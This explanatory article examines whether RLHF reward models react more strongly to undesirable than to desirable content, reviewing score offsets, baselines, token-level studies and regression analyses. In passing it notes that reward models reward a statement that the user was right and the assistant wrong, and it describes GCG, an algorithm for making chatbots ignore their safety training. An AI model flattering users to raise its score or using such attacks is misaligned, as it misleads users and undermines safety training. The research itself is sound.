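# Whether reward models react more strongly to undesirable content than to desirable content

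## What a reward model scores, and what an asymmetry would be

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which estimates how much people would prefer that answer. Chatbot developers train it on human raters' choices between answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

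Raters tend to choose helpful, courteous answers over insults and dangerous instructions, so a reward model fitted to their choices will usually score an insulting answer low and a kind one high. Researchers have asked whether the score falls further for an insult than it rises for a kindness. If the penalties are much larger than the rewards, a chatbot trained on the scores can raise its score more by avoiding anything risky than by being useful. The asymmetry is hard to test for because the scores have no natural zero and different reward models don't share a unit.

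### From choices to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs.

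The network itself starts out as an ordinary language model, which reads text and ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the conversion: the developer takes off that last layer, with its 50,000 or so outputs, and puts on a layer with one output. *BiasReducer* (2026) gives the usual form of the new layer. For a prompt x and an answer y,

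r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h is the list of numbers that makes up the network's internal state after reading both texts, w is a list of weights and b is a constant.

To fit this score to the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every item has a hidden strength p above zero and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training rule by writing each strength as e^r. The probability that the chosen answer wins then becomes

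P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that a rater will choose the higher-scoring answer. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a gap of 2 points, the higher-scoring answer has a predicted 88% chance, and with a gap of 5 points, 99.3%.

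The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training uses the slope of this loss (its gradient) to adjust the weights step by step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

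### Why a score of −9 may be no penalty at all

Suppose someone adds the same amount c to every score for one prompt. Nothing happens to the difference:

(r_chosen + c) − (r_rejected + c) = r_chosen − r_rejected

Adding the same amount c to the scores of both answers in a pair changes neither the predicted probability nor the loss. The amount can vary from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences.

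A score of −9 can be terrible in one reward model, ordinary in another and excellent in a third. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, a small model, "Hitler" and "murderers" both scored −9.5, close to the bottom. In Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, the average score was −9.3. An earlier version of the same Skywork model averaged −30.4, so a score of −9 would be far above average there. QRM-Llama3.1-8B averaged 16.6.

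Some developers choose what a score of zero means. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores after training so that answers written by the contractors averaged 0. Under that convention, a negative score means that an answer is worse than the average human-written one, at least on average across prompts. Without such a convention, a single score is hard to interpret, even within one model. The Interconnects newsletter post *Why reward models are key for alignment* shows an off-the-shelf reward model's scores for a sentence as it grows one word at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, "I love to walk the dog" 2.305, and "I love to walk the dog, what" −0.201.

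The main uses of reward models are just as indifferent to a constant. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Raising all n scores by the same amount leaves the winner in place. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* states where this process would end if it ran perfectly:

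π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the starting model's probability for the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant c to the score of every answer to a prompt multiplies each answer's weight by the same factor, e^(c/β), which cancels because the probabilities must sum to one. Some algorithms cancel the constant explicitly by sampling a group of answers to one prompt and subtracting the group's average score from each answer's score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that an added constant shifts that average by as much as it shifts the scores.

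Comparisons of scores across prompts also depend on each prompt's offset, which the loss leaves free. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies filtering a whole dataset by score, so that an answer to one prompt competes with answers to all the others. The researchers subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the top 30% of answers then had lower human helpfulness ratings for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The offsets evidently carry some information about quality. A measurement of asymmetry should still exclude them, because comparing an insulting answer to one question with a kind answer to another mixes the effect of the insult with the difference between the questions' offsets.

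Reward models also score on different scales. Among the ten models that Christian and colleagues scored, the standard deviation of scores was about 0.4 points in QRM-Gemma-2-27B and about 3.5 in the earlier Skywork model, so a one-point penalty that is severe in the first is slight in the second. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models for social bias. Because the scales differ, they compared the size of score gaps only within a model, and compared models by how often one answer beat another.

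### Effect size, slope and shape

Since only differences count, an asymmetry has to be a comparison between differences. The most direct way to make one is to compare effect sizes. Take a plain answer y₀, a version of it with an undesirable feature and a version with a desirable feature of about the same strength, all in reply to the same prompt. Then

cost of the bad feature = r(x, y₀) − r(x, y_bad)

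gain from the good feature = r(x, y_good) − r(x, y₀)

and the reward model is asymmetric if one is larger than the other. The score of y₀ is the neutral baseline. Any constant cancels in both lines.

Another way to measure asymmetry is to compare slopes. The word list AFINN-111 rates English words from −5 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). A researcher can fit one straight line to the reward model's scores for the negative words and another to its scores for the positive words, then see which is steeper. The steeper the line for the negative words, the more the model's scores differ between mildly unpleasant words and vile ones.

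Effect size and slope can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a reward model reacts more strongly to good or bad content. For example, a reward model might take off 5 points for any insult, mild or vicious, and add 1, 2 or 3 points for slight, marked or great kindness. It reacts more strongly to bad content at every level by effect size, but it is more sensitive to good content by slope, because the penalty stays the same however severe the insult is. A reward model reported to be "more sensitive to positive content" may therefore still penalize bad content very heavily.

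One can also ignore the labels "good" and "bad" and look at how widely all the scores spread and whether the longer tail points up or down. The usual measure of lopsidedness is skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, which is positive when the upper tail is longer. Raw scores can mislead because the tails are measured from the mean, not from zero. GRM-Gemma2-2B scored "LOVE" 4.56 and the lowest words −9.63, but its mean was −5.28, so "LOVE" was 9.8 points above the mean and the lowest words only 4.3 points below.

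The shape of a reward model's score distribution is weak evidence of how the model treats good and bad content, because the shape depends on which answers are scored. Most tokens in a vocabulary are poor answers to any question, so their scores will tend to cluster at the low end regardless of how the model treats insults and kindness.

### Why a yes/no label cannot show an asymmetry

Many datasets record only whether an answer is harmful. No quantity of such data can reveal an asymmetry in effect size. Suppose a regression on the label gives

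r = 1 + 2 × harmless

where "harmless" is 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. Since harmless = 1 − harmful, the same equation also reads

r = 3 − 2 × harmful

If a reward model scores harmless answers 2 points higher than harmful ones, the same coefficient can be described as a bonus for harmlessness or a penalty for harm. The data show only the gap between the two groups. Dividing that gap into a bonus and a penalty requires specifying the score an answer would have received with neither.

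Tests on pairs of answers have the same limitation. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used a dataset from the company Gretel with 1,183 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The five reward models they studied most closely scored the safe answer higher in 84% to 92% of the pairs. A model could produce that result by lowering the scores of unsafe answers or by raising the scores of safe ones.

What helps is a middle category. With labels for bad, neutral and good answers, the regression has two coefficients,

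r = n − β_bad × bad + β_good × good

where n is the neutral baseline, and the researcher can compare β_bad with β_good. The gender test in Ghazaryan and Dönmez has this three-way form, though with no good or bad side to it: the same sentence appears with a male, a female and a neutral pronoun, and the test pits each form against each of the others. A graded scale also does the job. Christian and colleagues worked with AFINN-111 and with a second word list, BING, that marks words only as positive or negative. BING can show that positive words score higher than negative ones, but only the graded list allows a slope on each side of zero.

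Averaging over many features can make even a well-designed comparison misleading. In the study by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, leading reward models looked fair, with overall stereotype scores near zero, because their preference for anti-stereotypical sentences about race and religion offset their preference for stereotypical ones about gender and profession. An average asymmetry of zero could likewise hide large penalties for slurs and large rewards for politeness.

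### Choosing the neutral answer

The middle category raises its own difficulty, as a made-up example shows. A user asks how to stop a tap from dripping. Three answers give the same correct instructions, but the first adds an insult, the second adds nothing and the third adds a kind word. A reward model scores them −4, 1 and 3. The table shows the effect of the insult and of the kind word against four possible baselines.

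| Baseline | Baseline score | Effect of the insult | Effect of the kind word | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plain answer | 1 | −5 | +2 | Insult |
| A curt answer in its place | −2 | −2 | +5 | Kind word |
| The zero of the scale | 0 | −4 | +3 | Insult |
| The zero, after adding 3 to every score | 0 | −1 | +6 | Kind word |

The last two rows show that zero on the score scale doesn't work as a baseline, because adding a constant to the scores reverses the result without changing the loss or any choice between answers. The midpoint between the insulting and the kind answer doesn't work either, because it makes the two effects equal whatever the scores are. That leaves a real answer as the baseline, but the first two rows give different results depending on which answer is used. Both the plain answer and the curt one are free of insults and kind words, so either could count as neutral.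 However, the curt answer is shorter, which may lower its score for reasons unrelated to tone. A researcher has to defend the choice of baseline, or at least show that the result holds with a different one.

The same reversal appears in published data on language models that act as judges. *AMEL* (2026) measured how a history of earlier yes-or-no verdicts shifts a judge's next one. A history full of "no" moved the judges by −0.113 on average and a history full of "yes" by +0.053, so the negative effect was about twice as large. But a balanced history, half yes and half no, also moved them, by −0.101. Relative to that balanced history, the history full of "no" adds only −0.012 and the history full of "yes" adds +0.154. This subtraction is rough because the averages come from different mixes of items. In a paired comparison of the same items, which avoids that problem, *AMEL* reports negative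 shifts 1.52 times as large as the positive ones. It is also unclear whether the balanced history is neutral, since it too consists of judgements and may itself make the judges more critical.

### Undesirable content and score-lowering content

In this literature, "negative" can mean that a feature of an answer lowers the score or that people consider it undesirable. Riggs and Brinkmann use the first meaning. One of the clearest negative features in their reward model was the web address, which lowered the score sharply even though a link is often what a user needs. A statement that the user was right and the assistant wrong raised the score considerably, even after a simple factual question, though most people would call that flattery.

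An undesirable feature is one that is bad according to people or the developer's guidelines, while a score-lowering feature is one whose presence lowers the reward model's score. Desirable and score-raising features differ in the same way. It is safer to keep these terms separate, because a list of the strongest score-lowering features shows only what a reward model penalises. Someone must judge, independently of the scores, which items on the list are bad before it can show how the model treats undesirable content.

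A heavy penalty for truly undesirable content is not necessarily a bias either. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into the share of raters expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer, so in principle one can check the gap against raters' actual choices. In the dripping tap example, the 5-point gap predicts that raters will choose the plain answer over the insulting one 99.3% of the time, and the 2-point gap predicts that they will choose the kind answer over the plain one 88% of the time. If they do, the reward model is asymmetric and also correct. If they choose the plain answer over the insulting one only 88% of the time, that gap should be 2 points, so it is 3 points too large.

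Checking score gaps against raters' choices works best where raters are divided. A gap of 7 points predicts that raters will choose the higher-scored answer 99.9% of the time, and a gap of 5 points predicts 99.3%. Telling those rates apart would take many hundreds of choices between the same two answers. The penalty is likely to be largest for content such as gross insults and dangerous instructions, but its size is hardest to verify there because raters come close to agreeing.

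## Scoring every possible one-word answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, emoji or bits of code. Its vocabulary is finite, so a researcher can score every possible one-token answer to a question. Christian and colleagues did this for ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They found that scores rise more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing instead, scores on average changed more steeply across negative words than across positive ones.

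This is the most direct measurement of sensitivity to good and bad content. It seems to contradict the idea that reward models react more strongly to bad content, but whether it does depends on what the slopes measure.

### The models and their word lists

Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, as it stood on 14 January 2025. The tenth, GRM-Gemma2-2B, was the leading model with 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The largest models had 27 billion. Four models were built on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The other six were built on Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000. Scoring every token with every model therefore gives roughly 1.8 million scores per question.

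The researchers also tried a more conventional method, looking at the words a trained chatbot is most likely to produce. Many of the top-ranked words were common openers such as "The" and "A". The reward models' lists were easier to interpret, though they differed a great deal between models.

GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder" and "Wonder". ("Sonder" is the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.) It gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanities and words for violence. GRM-Llama3.2-3B, from the same developer, scored "freedom" highest, but most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of code, with ".assertFalse" last. Names of minority groups also appeared near the bottom of both lists.

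A low score mostly marks content that people find repugnant in the first model, but mostly marks text that doesn't answer the question in the second. Even in the first model, low scores match undesirable content only loosely, since "pathologist" scored −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31.

### The long upper tail

All ten score distributions were positively skewed, with the longer tail toward high scores. Christian and colleagues calculated the skewness over the tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share.

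| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.14 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | −6.78 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | −5.28 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.61 | 3.09 | 1.13 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −18.70 | 2.39 | 1.12 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.03 | under 0.04 | 1.06 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.42 | 3.46 | 0.88 |
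| GRM-Llama3-8B | −14.24 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.27 | 1.01 | 0.07 |

Skew varies widely between models. The last distribution in the table, from a Skywork model built on Gemma 2, is practically symmetric, with a skewness of 0.07. An earlier version of that model, built on the same base, has a skewness of 0.88. Reward models therefore don't all have a long upper tail, even when they come from the same developer.

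The choice of baseline matters again for GRM-Gemma2-2B, whose scores run from −9.63 to about 4.6. The lowest-scoring words are further from zero than the highest-scoring word, "LOVE", but "LOVE" is further from the mean. It is about 7 standard deviations above the mean, while the lowest words are 3 below. The mean covers only the shared tokens, and the extremes come from the whole Gemma vocabulary. This hardly affects the comparison, because "LOVE" and the same lowest word are also the extremes among the shared tokens.

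The mean isn't a neutral baseline either. The average token is a poor answer to any question, so it probably scores below a sensible but unremarkable word such as "furniture". If ordinary nouns score above the midpoint between the two extremes, about −2.5, the lowest words are further from neutral than "LOVE" is, and the reverse is true if they score lower. The skewness figures don't show which is the case.

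Christian and colleagues suggest that positive skew may be useful in training. Reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot towards high-scoring answers, so it matters most that the reward model can distinguish good answers from very good ones.

### Slopes for positive and negative words

To connect the scores with good and bad content, the researchers matched tokens to BING and AFINN-111, two word lists compiled by human experts. Positive words scored higher than negative ones on both lists, as expected when the question asks for the greatest thing ever. The positive words' scores also varied more.

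Only the graded ratings in AFINN-111 allow a comparison of slopes. In eight of the ten models, the line fitted to positive words was steeper than the line fitted to negative words.

They then tested the difference between the two slopes across the ten models and found t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05. The t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, which estimates how much that average would vary by chance between sets of ten models. The 9 is the number of models minus one. If there were no difference on average, a t statistic at least this far from zero would occur about 3% of the time.

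That is moderate evidence. An average over models can also depend heavily on those with widely spread scores, unless the researcher first puts all the scores on a common scale. Counting models avoids this problem but gives a weaker result, because eight or more of the ten would lean towards the positive side about 5% of the time even if each were equally likely to lean either way. The ten models also aren't independent, since three come from Skywork, three from the developer of the GRM series and two from the developer of the QRM series.

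A second positive question used "best" in place of "greatest". Nine of the ten models had a steeper slope for positive words, and the score distributions were again positively skewed. This mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on one adjective, because the two questions mean nearly the same thing and their scores correlate strongly.

### The same words as answers to "worst"

The researchers also asked "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" Negative words scored higher on this question, and on average the slope was significantly steeper for negative words than for positive ones. But only five of the ten models individually showed this reversal. Christian and colleagues write in their introduction that a negative question inverts the bias, but they don't mention there that half the models didn't show the reversal.

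The reversal suggests that the slopes may measure how well a word answers the question. When the question asks for the greatest thing ever, "good" is a weak answer and "love" is a strong one, so scores should rise along the positive side. "Nuisance" and "genocide" are both wrong answers, so there is less reason for their scores to differ. If the question asks for the worst thing, the positive words become the wrong answers. Christian and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that sensitivity to a token's "appropriateness" depends on how the question is framed.

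The skewness supports the same explanation. The distribution for "worst" still had its longer tail at the top, although that tail now consisted largely of negative words. For any question, a few tokens are good answers and most are bad ones, whether or not the right answers are pleasant.

If the slopes mostly measure fit to the question, they are weak evidence about valence, meaning whether a word is good or bad in itself. A hypothetical reward model shows how much the effects of fit and valence can differ. Suppose it adds 3 points per step of sentiment strength to words on the side the question asks for, and nothing to words on the other side. Whatever the question, it also subtracts 1 point per step of badness and adds half a point per step of goodness, so it penalizes bad content twice as heavily as it rewards good content.

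| Question | Words | Effect of fit per step | Effect of valence per step | Total change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing | Positive | +3 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Greatest thing | Negative | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Worst thing | Negative | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Worst thing | Positive | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The regression line would be steeper for positive words under "greatest" (3.5 against 1) and for negative words under "worst" (2 against 0.5). Christian and colleagues found this pattern on average. Here it comes from a reward model with a strong bias against bad content, but a reward model with no such bias would produce it too, and the slopes are compatible with an asymmetry in either direction.

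Fit alone doesn't obviously explain why the reversal appeared in only five models when the original effect appeared in eight or nine. Valence may also matter and partly mask the effect of fit under "worst". The difference may also be due to chance, since there were only ten models, all related.

### Answers that score high or low on both questions

When Christian and colleagues plotted each token's score on the "best" question against its score on the "worst" question, the plot was roughly funnel-shaped. Many tokens scored low on both questions, some scored high on one and low on the other, and a few scored high on both. Those few included "sonder", non-committal answers such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible". If the reward models had treated "worst" as the exact opposite of "best", the plot would have been a falling line, with every token that scored high on one question scoring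 low on the other.

The researchers then ranked the tokens in two further ways. One was to subtract each token's "worst" score from its "best" score, which picks out the words that fit one question and not the other. "Joy", "happiness" and "bliss" came near the top for many of the models, and "war", "death" and "cancer" near the bottom. In GRM-Llama3-8B, "pizza" took the highest places, with "bacon" and "tacos" a little further down.

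Adding the two scores is more useful for separating valence from fit. If a good answer to one question is an equally bad answer to the other, the effect of fit cancels and the sum reflects how the model scores the word regardless of the question. Hedges such as "subjective", "depends" and "opinion" had the highest sums. "Love" also ranked high in several models, although it is an absurd answer to the question about the worst thing ever. Slurs, sexual terms, names of groups of people and fragments of code had sums among the lowest.

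"War", "murder" and "cancer" were absent from the bottom of the list of sums. Their low scores as answers to "greatest" seem to come largely from being the wrong answer, whereas slurs score low on either question. So some undesirable content does carry a penalty of its own, and some pleasant words probably carry a bonus. The lists give only an order, so they don't show whether the penalty is larger than the bonus. The cancellation is also imperfect, because the hedges are passable answers to both questions without being pleasant words.

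### Searching for longer answers

Scoring every longer answer is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows more than 65 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues instead searched for answers that get very high or very low rewards from GRM-Gemma2-2B. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm designed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. GCG starts from a string such as "x x x" and uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would move the score in the desired direction. It then tries some of them, keeps a promising one and repeats. The length stays the same because the algorithm only swaps tokens.

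| Length of answer | Question | Highest score found | Lowest score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token (every token scored) | Greatest thing | 4.6 | −9.6 |
| Two or three tokens | Greatest thing | 9.4 | −12.6 |
| Two or three tokens | Best thing | 8.3 | −12.4 |
| Two or three tokens | Worst thing | 4.6 | −12.5 |
| Longer | Best thing | 9.7 | −17.0 |
| Longer | Worst thing | 7.7 | −16.0 |

The high-scoring one-word answers were recognizable replies, such as "LIFE" and "LOVE" in bold type for the greatest thing and "regret" and "despair" for the worst. The lowest-scoring answers were mostly programming terms that make no sense as replies. The violent words did not score lowest, although the reward model had room to mark them down further, because longer answers can score far below the lowest single word.

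The best short answer to the "worst" question scored about 5 points lower than the best short answer to the "greatest" question. Nonsense strings scored almost the same on both, at −12.5 and −12.6, so different offsets between the questions probably don't explain the gap. The best answer scored 22 points above the nonsense strings for "greatest" and 17 above them for "worst". A correct negative answer therefore seems to score lower than a correct positive one, either because negative words carry a penalty or because positive words carry a bonus.

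The longer answers to "worst" fit this interpretation. Neither of the top two named anything bad. One said that the matter was subjective, and the other that it was debated and impossible to measure. Christian and colleagues suggest that the reward model may generally penalize negative sentiment, even where it is appropriate. But one of the top answers to the positive question was also evasive, denying that there was a universal best thing.

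These results concern one small reward model. GCG can also miss better answers, because it improves a string step by step and may get stuck. Christian and colleagues present the search in their introduction as extending the asymmetries to longer answers, but acknowledge in their limitations that they didn't formally test the framing effect on longer text.

### Common words score higher

A word's score was related to its frequency as well as its sentiment, and more common words tended to score higher. The researchers took word frequencies from a list based on the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English. The relationship between frequency and score was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". The researchers compare it to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things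 they have encountered often.

Positive words are generally more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis with sentiment held constant. The relationship remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Sentiment therefore explained much of the apparent effect of frequency on the positive questions, while frequency seems to have an effect independent of sentiment on the negative question.

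Word frequency could also confound the slopes, because the regressions behind the main result used sentiment alone. If strongly positive words such as "love" are more common than mildly positive ones, frequency could account for part of the steeper positive slope. If they are rarer, the true slope would be steeper still. Regressions that include both sentiment and frequency, fitted separately to positive and negative words, would distinguish these possibilities.

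Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the language models that developers train into reward models. These language models assign high probabilities to common words, and some of that preference may remain after training on human choices.

### From single words to real answers

Reward models are trained on complete answers, usually sentences or paragraphs long, so a single word is an unusual input even when the question asks for one. Small changes in form can have large effects on the score. For example, GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28, a difference of about one point from capitalization alone.

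Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that reward models scored words unique to African American Vernacular English above words unique to Standard American English when each word stood alone. But in full reasoning problems, the models often penalized the African American dialect, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. The sentiment slopes could also change in longer text, since a kind word may barely raise the score of a wrong answer and an insult may greatly lower the score of a correct one.

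The word lists are also a rough measure of good and bad content. They rate each word's emotional tone without context, so "murder" gets the same rating whether an answer condemns it or recommends it. A word's tone also doesn't determine whether it is a good answer. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the model Christian and colleagues use to illustrate the regression, "disputed" ranked third in the whole vocabulary, ahead of "happiness".

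No one seems to have independently replicated the slope result, either with full-length answers or with other reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ten reward models on 54 wordings of the question, half of them negative, but it compared the ranks of words between base models, and ranks don't show the size of the score gaps. All ten reward models are built on language models from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

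### Would asking "which is worse?" change the result?

Christian and colleagues argue that the flatter slope for negative words could be a safety problem, because steering a chatbot away from harmful answers requires a reward model that is sensitive enough to differences among bad answers. The flat slope matters when every answer the chatbot produces is harmful, since training then only weakly favors the mildest. It does no damage if at least one answer is acceptable, because the reward model only has to score that answer above the harmful ones.

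One proposed cause is that developers usually ask raters which of two answers is better, and almost never which is worse. This wording might widen the range of scores on the positive side and compress it on the negative side.

The training loss depends only on which answer each rater marked as chosen, so the conjecture works only if asking which answer is worse, rather than which is better, changes some of those choices. Christian and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by the psychologists Shafir, Simonson and Tversky that describes such a case. People choosing between two holidays tended to prefer the one with striking attractions and striking drawbacks over a plainer one, but when asked which to cancel, they tended to cancel that same holiday.

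Something similar could happen when raters compare a brilliant but offensive answer with a dull but harmless one. They might look for strengths and choose the brilliant answer when asked which is better, but look for faults and choose the same answer when asked which is worse, which would reverse the label. Pairs in which one answer is better in every respect would keep their labels, so the effect on the reward model would depend on how many pairs in the data have strengths on both sides.

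The conjecture remains untested. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters, asking one group which answer is better and the other which is worse, and training a reward model on each set of labels from the same starting point. If the conjecture is right, the reward model trained on the "worse" labels should distinguish more sharply among bad answers.

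## Regressing scores on labelled features of real dialogues

Chatbots rarely answer in one word, so researchers also need to measure the effect of an insult or a refusal in longer text. One way is to take real dialogues, label the features of each answer and fit a regression that attributes part of the score to each feature. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of this method, on two small reward models. In the model trained on safety data, the label "harmless" went with a score 2.09 points higher, about twice the difference for "helpful". A yes/no label can't show whether harm lowers the score or harmlessness raises it, so this result may not reflect a strong reaction to harmful content.

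### The dialogues and the labels

The dialogues come from hh-rlhf, a dataset of 160,800 preference pairs published by the AI company Anthropic. Each pair contains two mostly identical conversations with different assistant replies. Raters chose the more helpful or less harmful one.

Both reward models come from the open-source project OpenAssistant and have 435 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the smallest model Christian and colleagues tested. OpenAssistant trained the first on three datasets covering question answering, summaries and instructions, and the second on those three plus Anthropic's hh-rlhf. Comparing the two shows roughly what hh-rlhf added.

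The language model GPT-4 Turbo then labelled 19 properties of every conversation. Most labels were yes or no, such as whether the last response contained an insult. Sentiment was labelled negative, neutral or positive, and two labels were lists, one of topics and one of the groups an answer discriminated against. The researchers had also tried grades from 1 to 3, which would have suited a test for asymmetry better, but the grades were inconsistent.

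Revel and colleagues call helpfulness and harmlessness "target features", because they are what the reward model is supposed to learn. The other 17 are "spoiler features", which it may learn by accident. Spoiler features include desirable ones, such as honesty and eloquence, as well as undesirable ones, such as insults and breaches of privacy.

### The feature imprint

The researchers fitted the same regression to each reward model's scores:

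r(t) = α_i + β₁ × feature₁(t) + β₂ × feature₂(t) + … + ε

Here r(t) is the score of conversation t, which belongs to pair i. A yes/no feature is 1 if the conversation has it and 0 if not. Its coefficient β, the "feature imprint", is the difference in score between conversations with and without the feature when all the other labels are the same. The error term ε is the part of the score that the labels don't explain.

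The remaining term, α_i, is a separate constant for each pair, known as a fixed effect. It absorbs whatever the two conversations have in common, including the prompt's arbitrary offset. Subtracting one conversation's equation from the other's removes it:

r_chosen − r_rejected = β₁ × (feature₁ of chosen − feature₁ of rejected) + … + error

Each coefficient therefore depends on the pairs in which that feature differs. GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, which leaves about 43,000 pairs for estimating those two coefficients.

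| Feature | Imprint before hh-rlhf | Imprint after hh-rlhf | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 | 94% | 90% |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 | 78% | 70% |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 | 32% | 27% |
| Sentiment, per step | 0.59 | 0.77 | – | – |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 | 96% | 94% |
| Manipulative | −0.17 | −0.18 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
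| Discriminatory | −0.02 | −0.21 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Contains an insult | 0.11 | −0.24 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 | 87% | 80% |
| Creative | −0.31 | −0.38 | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Presents itself as human | −0.92 | −0.61 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.20 | −0.62 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

All the values are statistically significant except the "before" values for discrimination and insults.

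The first reward model scored harmless answers lower than comparable harmful ones, while the second scored them 2.09 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 2.09-point gap means raters would be expected to choose the harmless answer 89% of the time. The imprints of sexual content and breaches of privacy changed from positive to negative. The two models' scores span similar ranges (−6.9 to 7.1 and −8.5 to 6.2), so a change of scale probably doesn't explain these shifts.

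The smaller coefficients are easy to misread because each one holds the other labels fixed. The coefficient for insults lowers the score by only 0.24 points, but an insulting answer will often also be labelled harmful and negative, and the three coefficients together lower its score by 3.1 points relative to a harmless, neutral answer. Likewise, the negative coefficient for coherence compares coherent answers with incoherent ones that are just as helpful and eloquent, and such incoherent answers must be unusual.

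Refusals show how the coefficients combine. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo labels a refusal as harmless but unhelpful. If the effects add up, as the regression assumes, the refusal scores 0.47 points lower than a helpful answer to an innocent question (0.61 − 1.08) and 1.62 points higher than a helpful but harmful answer (0.61 − 1.08 + 2.09).

### Are the largest effects penalties?

In their main text, Revel and colleagues treat the privacy coefficient as a penalty for breaking privacy, but in their summary of the results they list it as "privacy-preserving" among the top features driving rewards.

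For a typical answer in the dataset, the penalties are larger than the rewards. Most answers are harmless, helpful, honest and coherent, and most aren't eloquent. For such an answer with neutral sentiment, becoming harmful lowers the score by 2.09 points, breaking privacy by 1.10 and becoming unhelpful by 1.08. The largest gains are 0.81 for eloquence and 0.77 for positive sentiment.

This is weak evidence of an asymmetry, because the features aren't matched for strength. "Harmful" can cover anything from a careless remark to help with a murder, whereas a one-step increase in positive sentiment may reflect only a cheerful phrase.

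The three-valued sentiment label could have been a better test, but the regression gives it a single coefficient. This forces the step from negative to neutral to have the same effect as the step from neutral to positive. Separate coefficients for negative and positive answers would let the two effects differ.

### The angle between two pairs of scores

Revel and colleagues also studied how each pair's scores differed between the two reward models. They treated each model's scores for a pair as a point, with the chosen answer's score on one axis and the rejected answer's on the other. The "reward shift" is the angle between the two models' points, seen from the origin. The researchers regressed this angle on the labels, with separate coefficients for the chosen and the rejected answer. The coefficients must be in degrees, because an angle in radians can't exceed 3.14.

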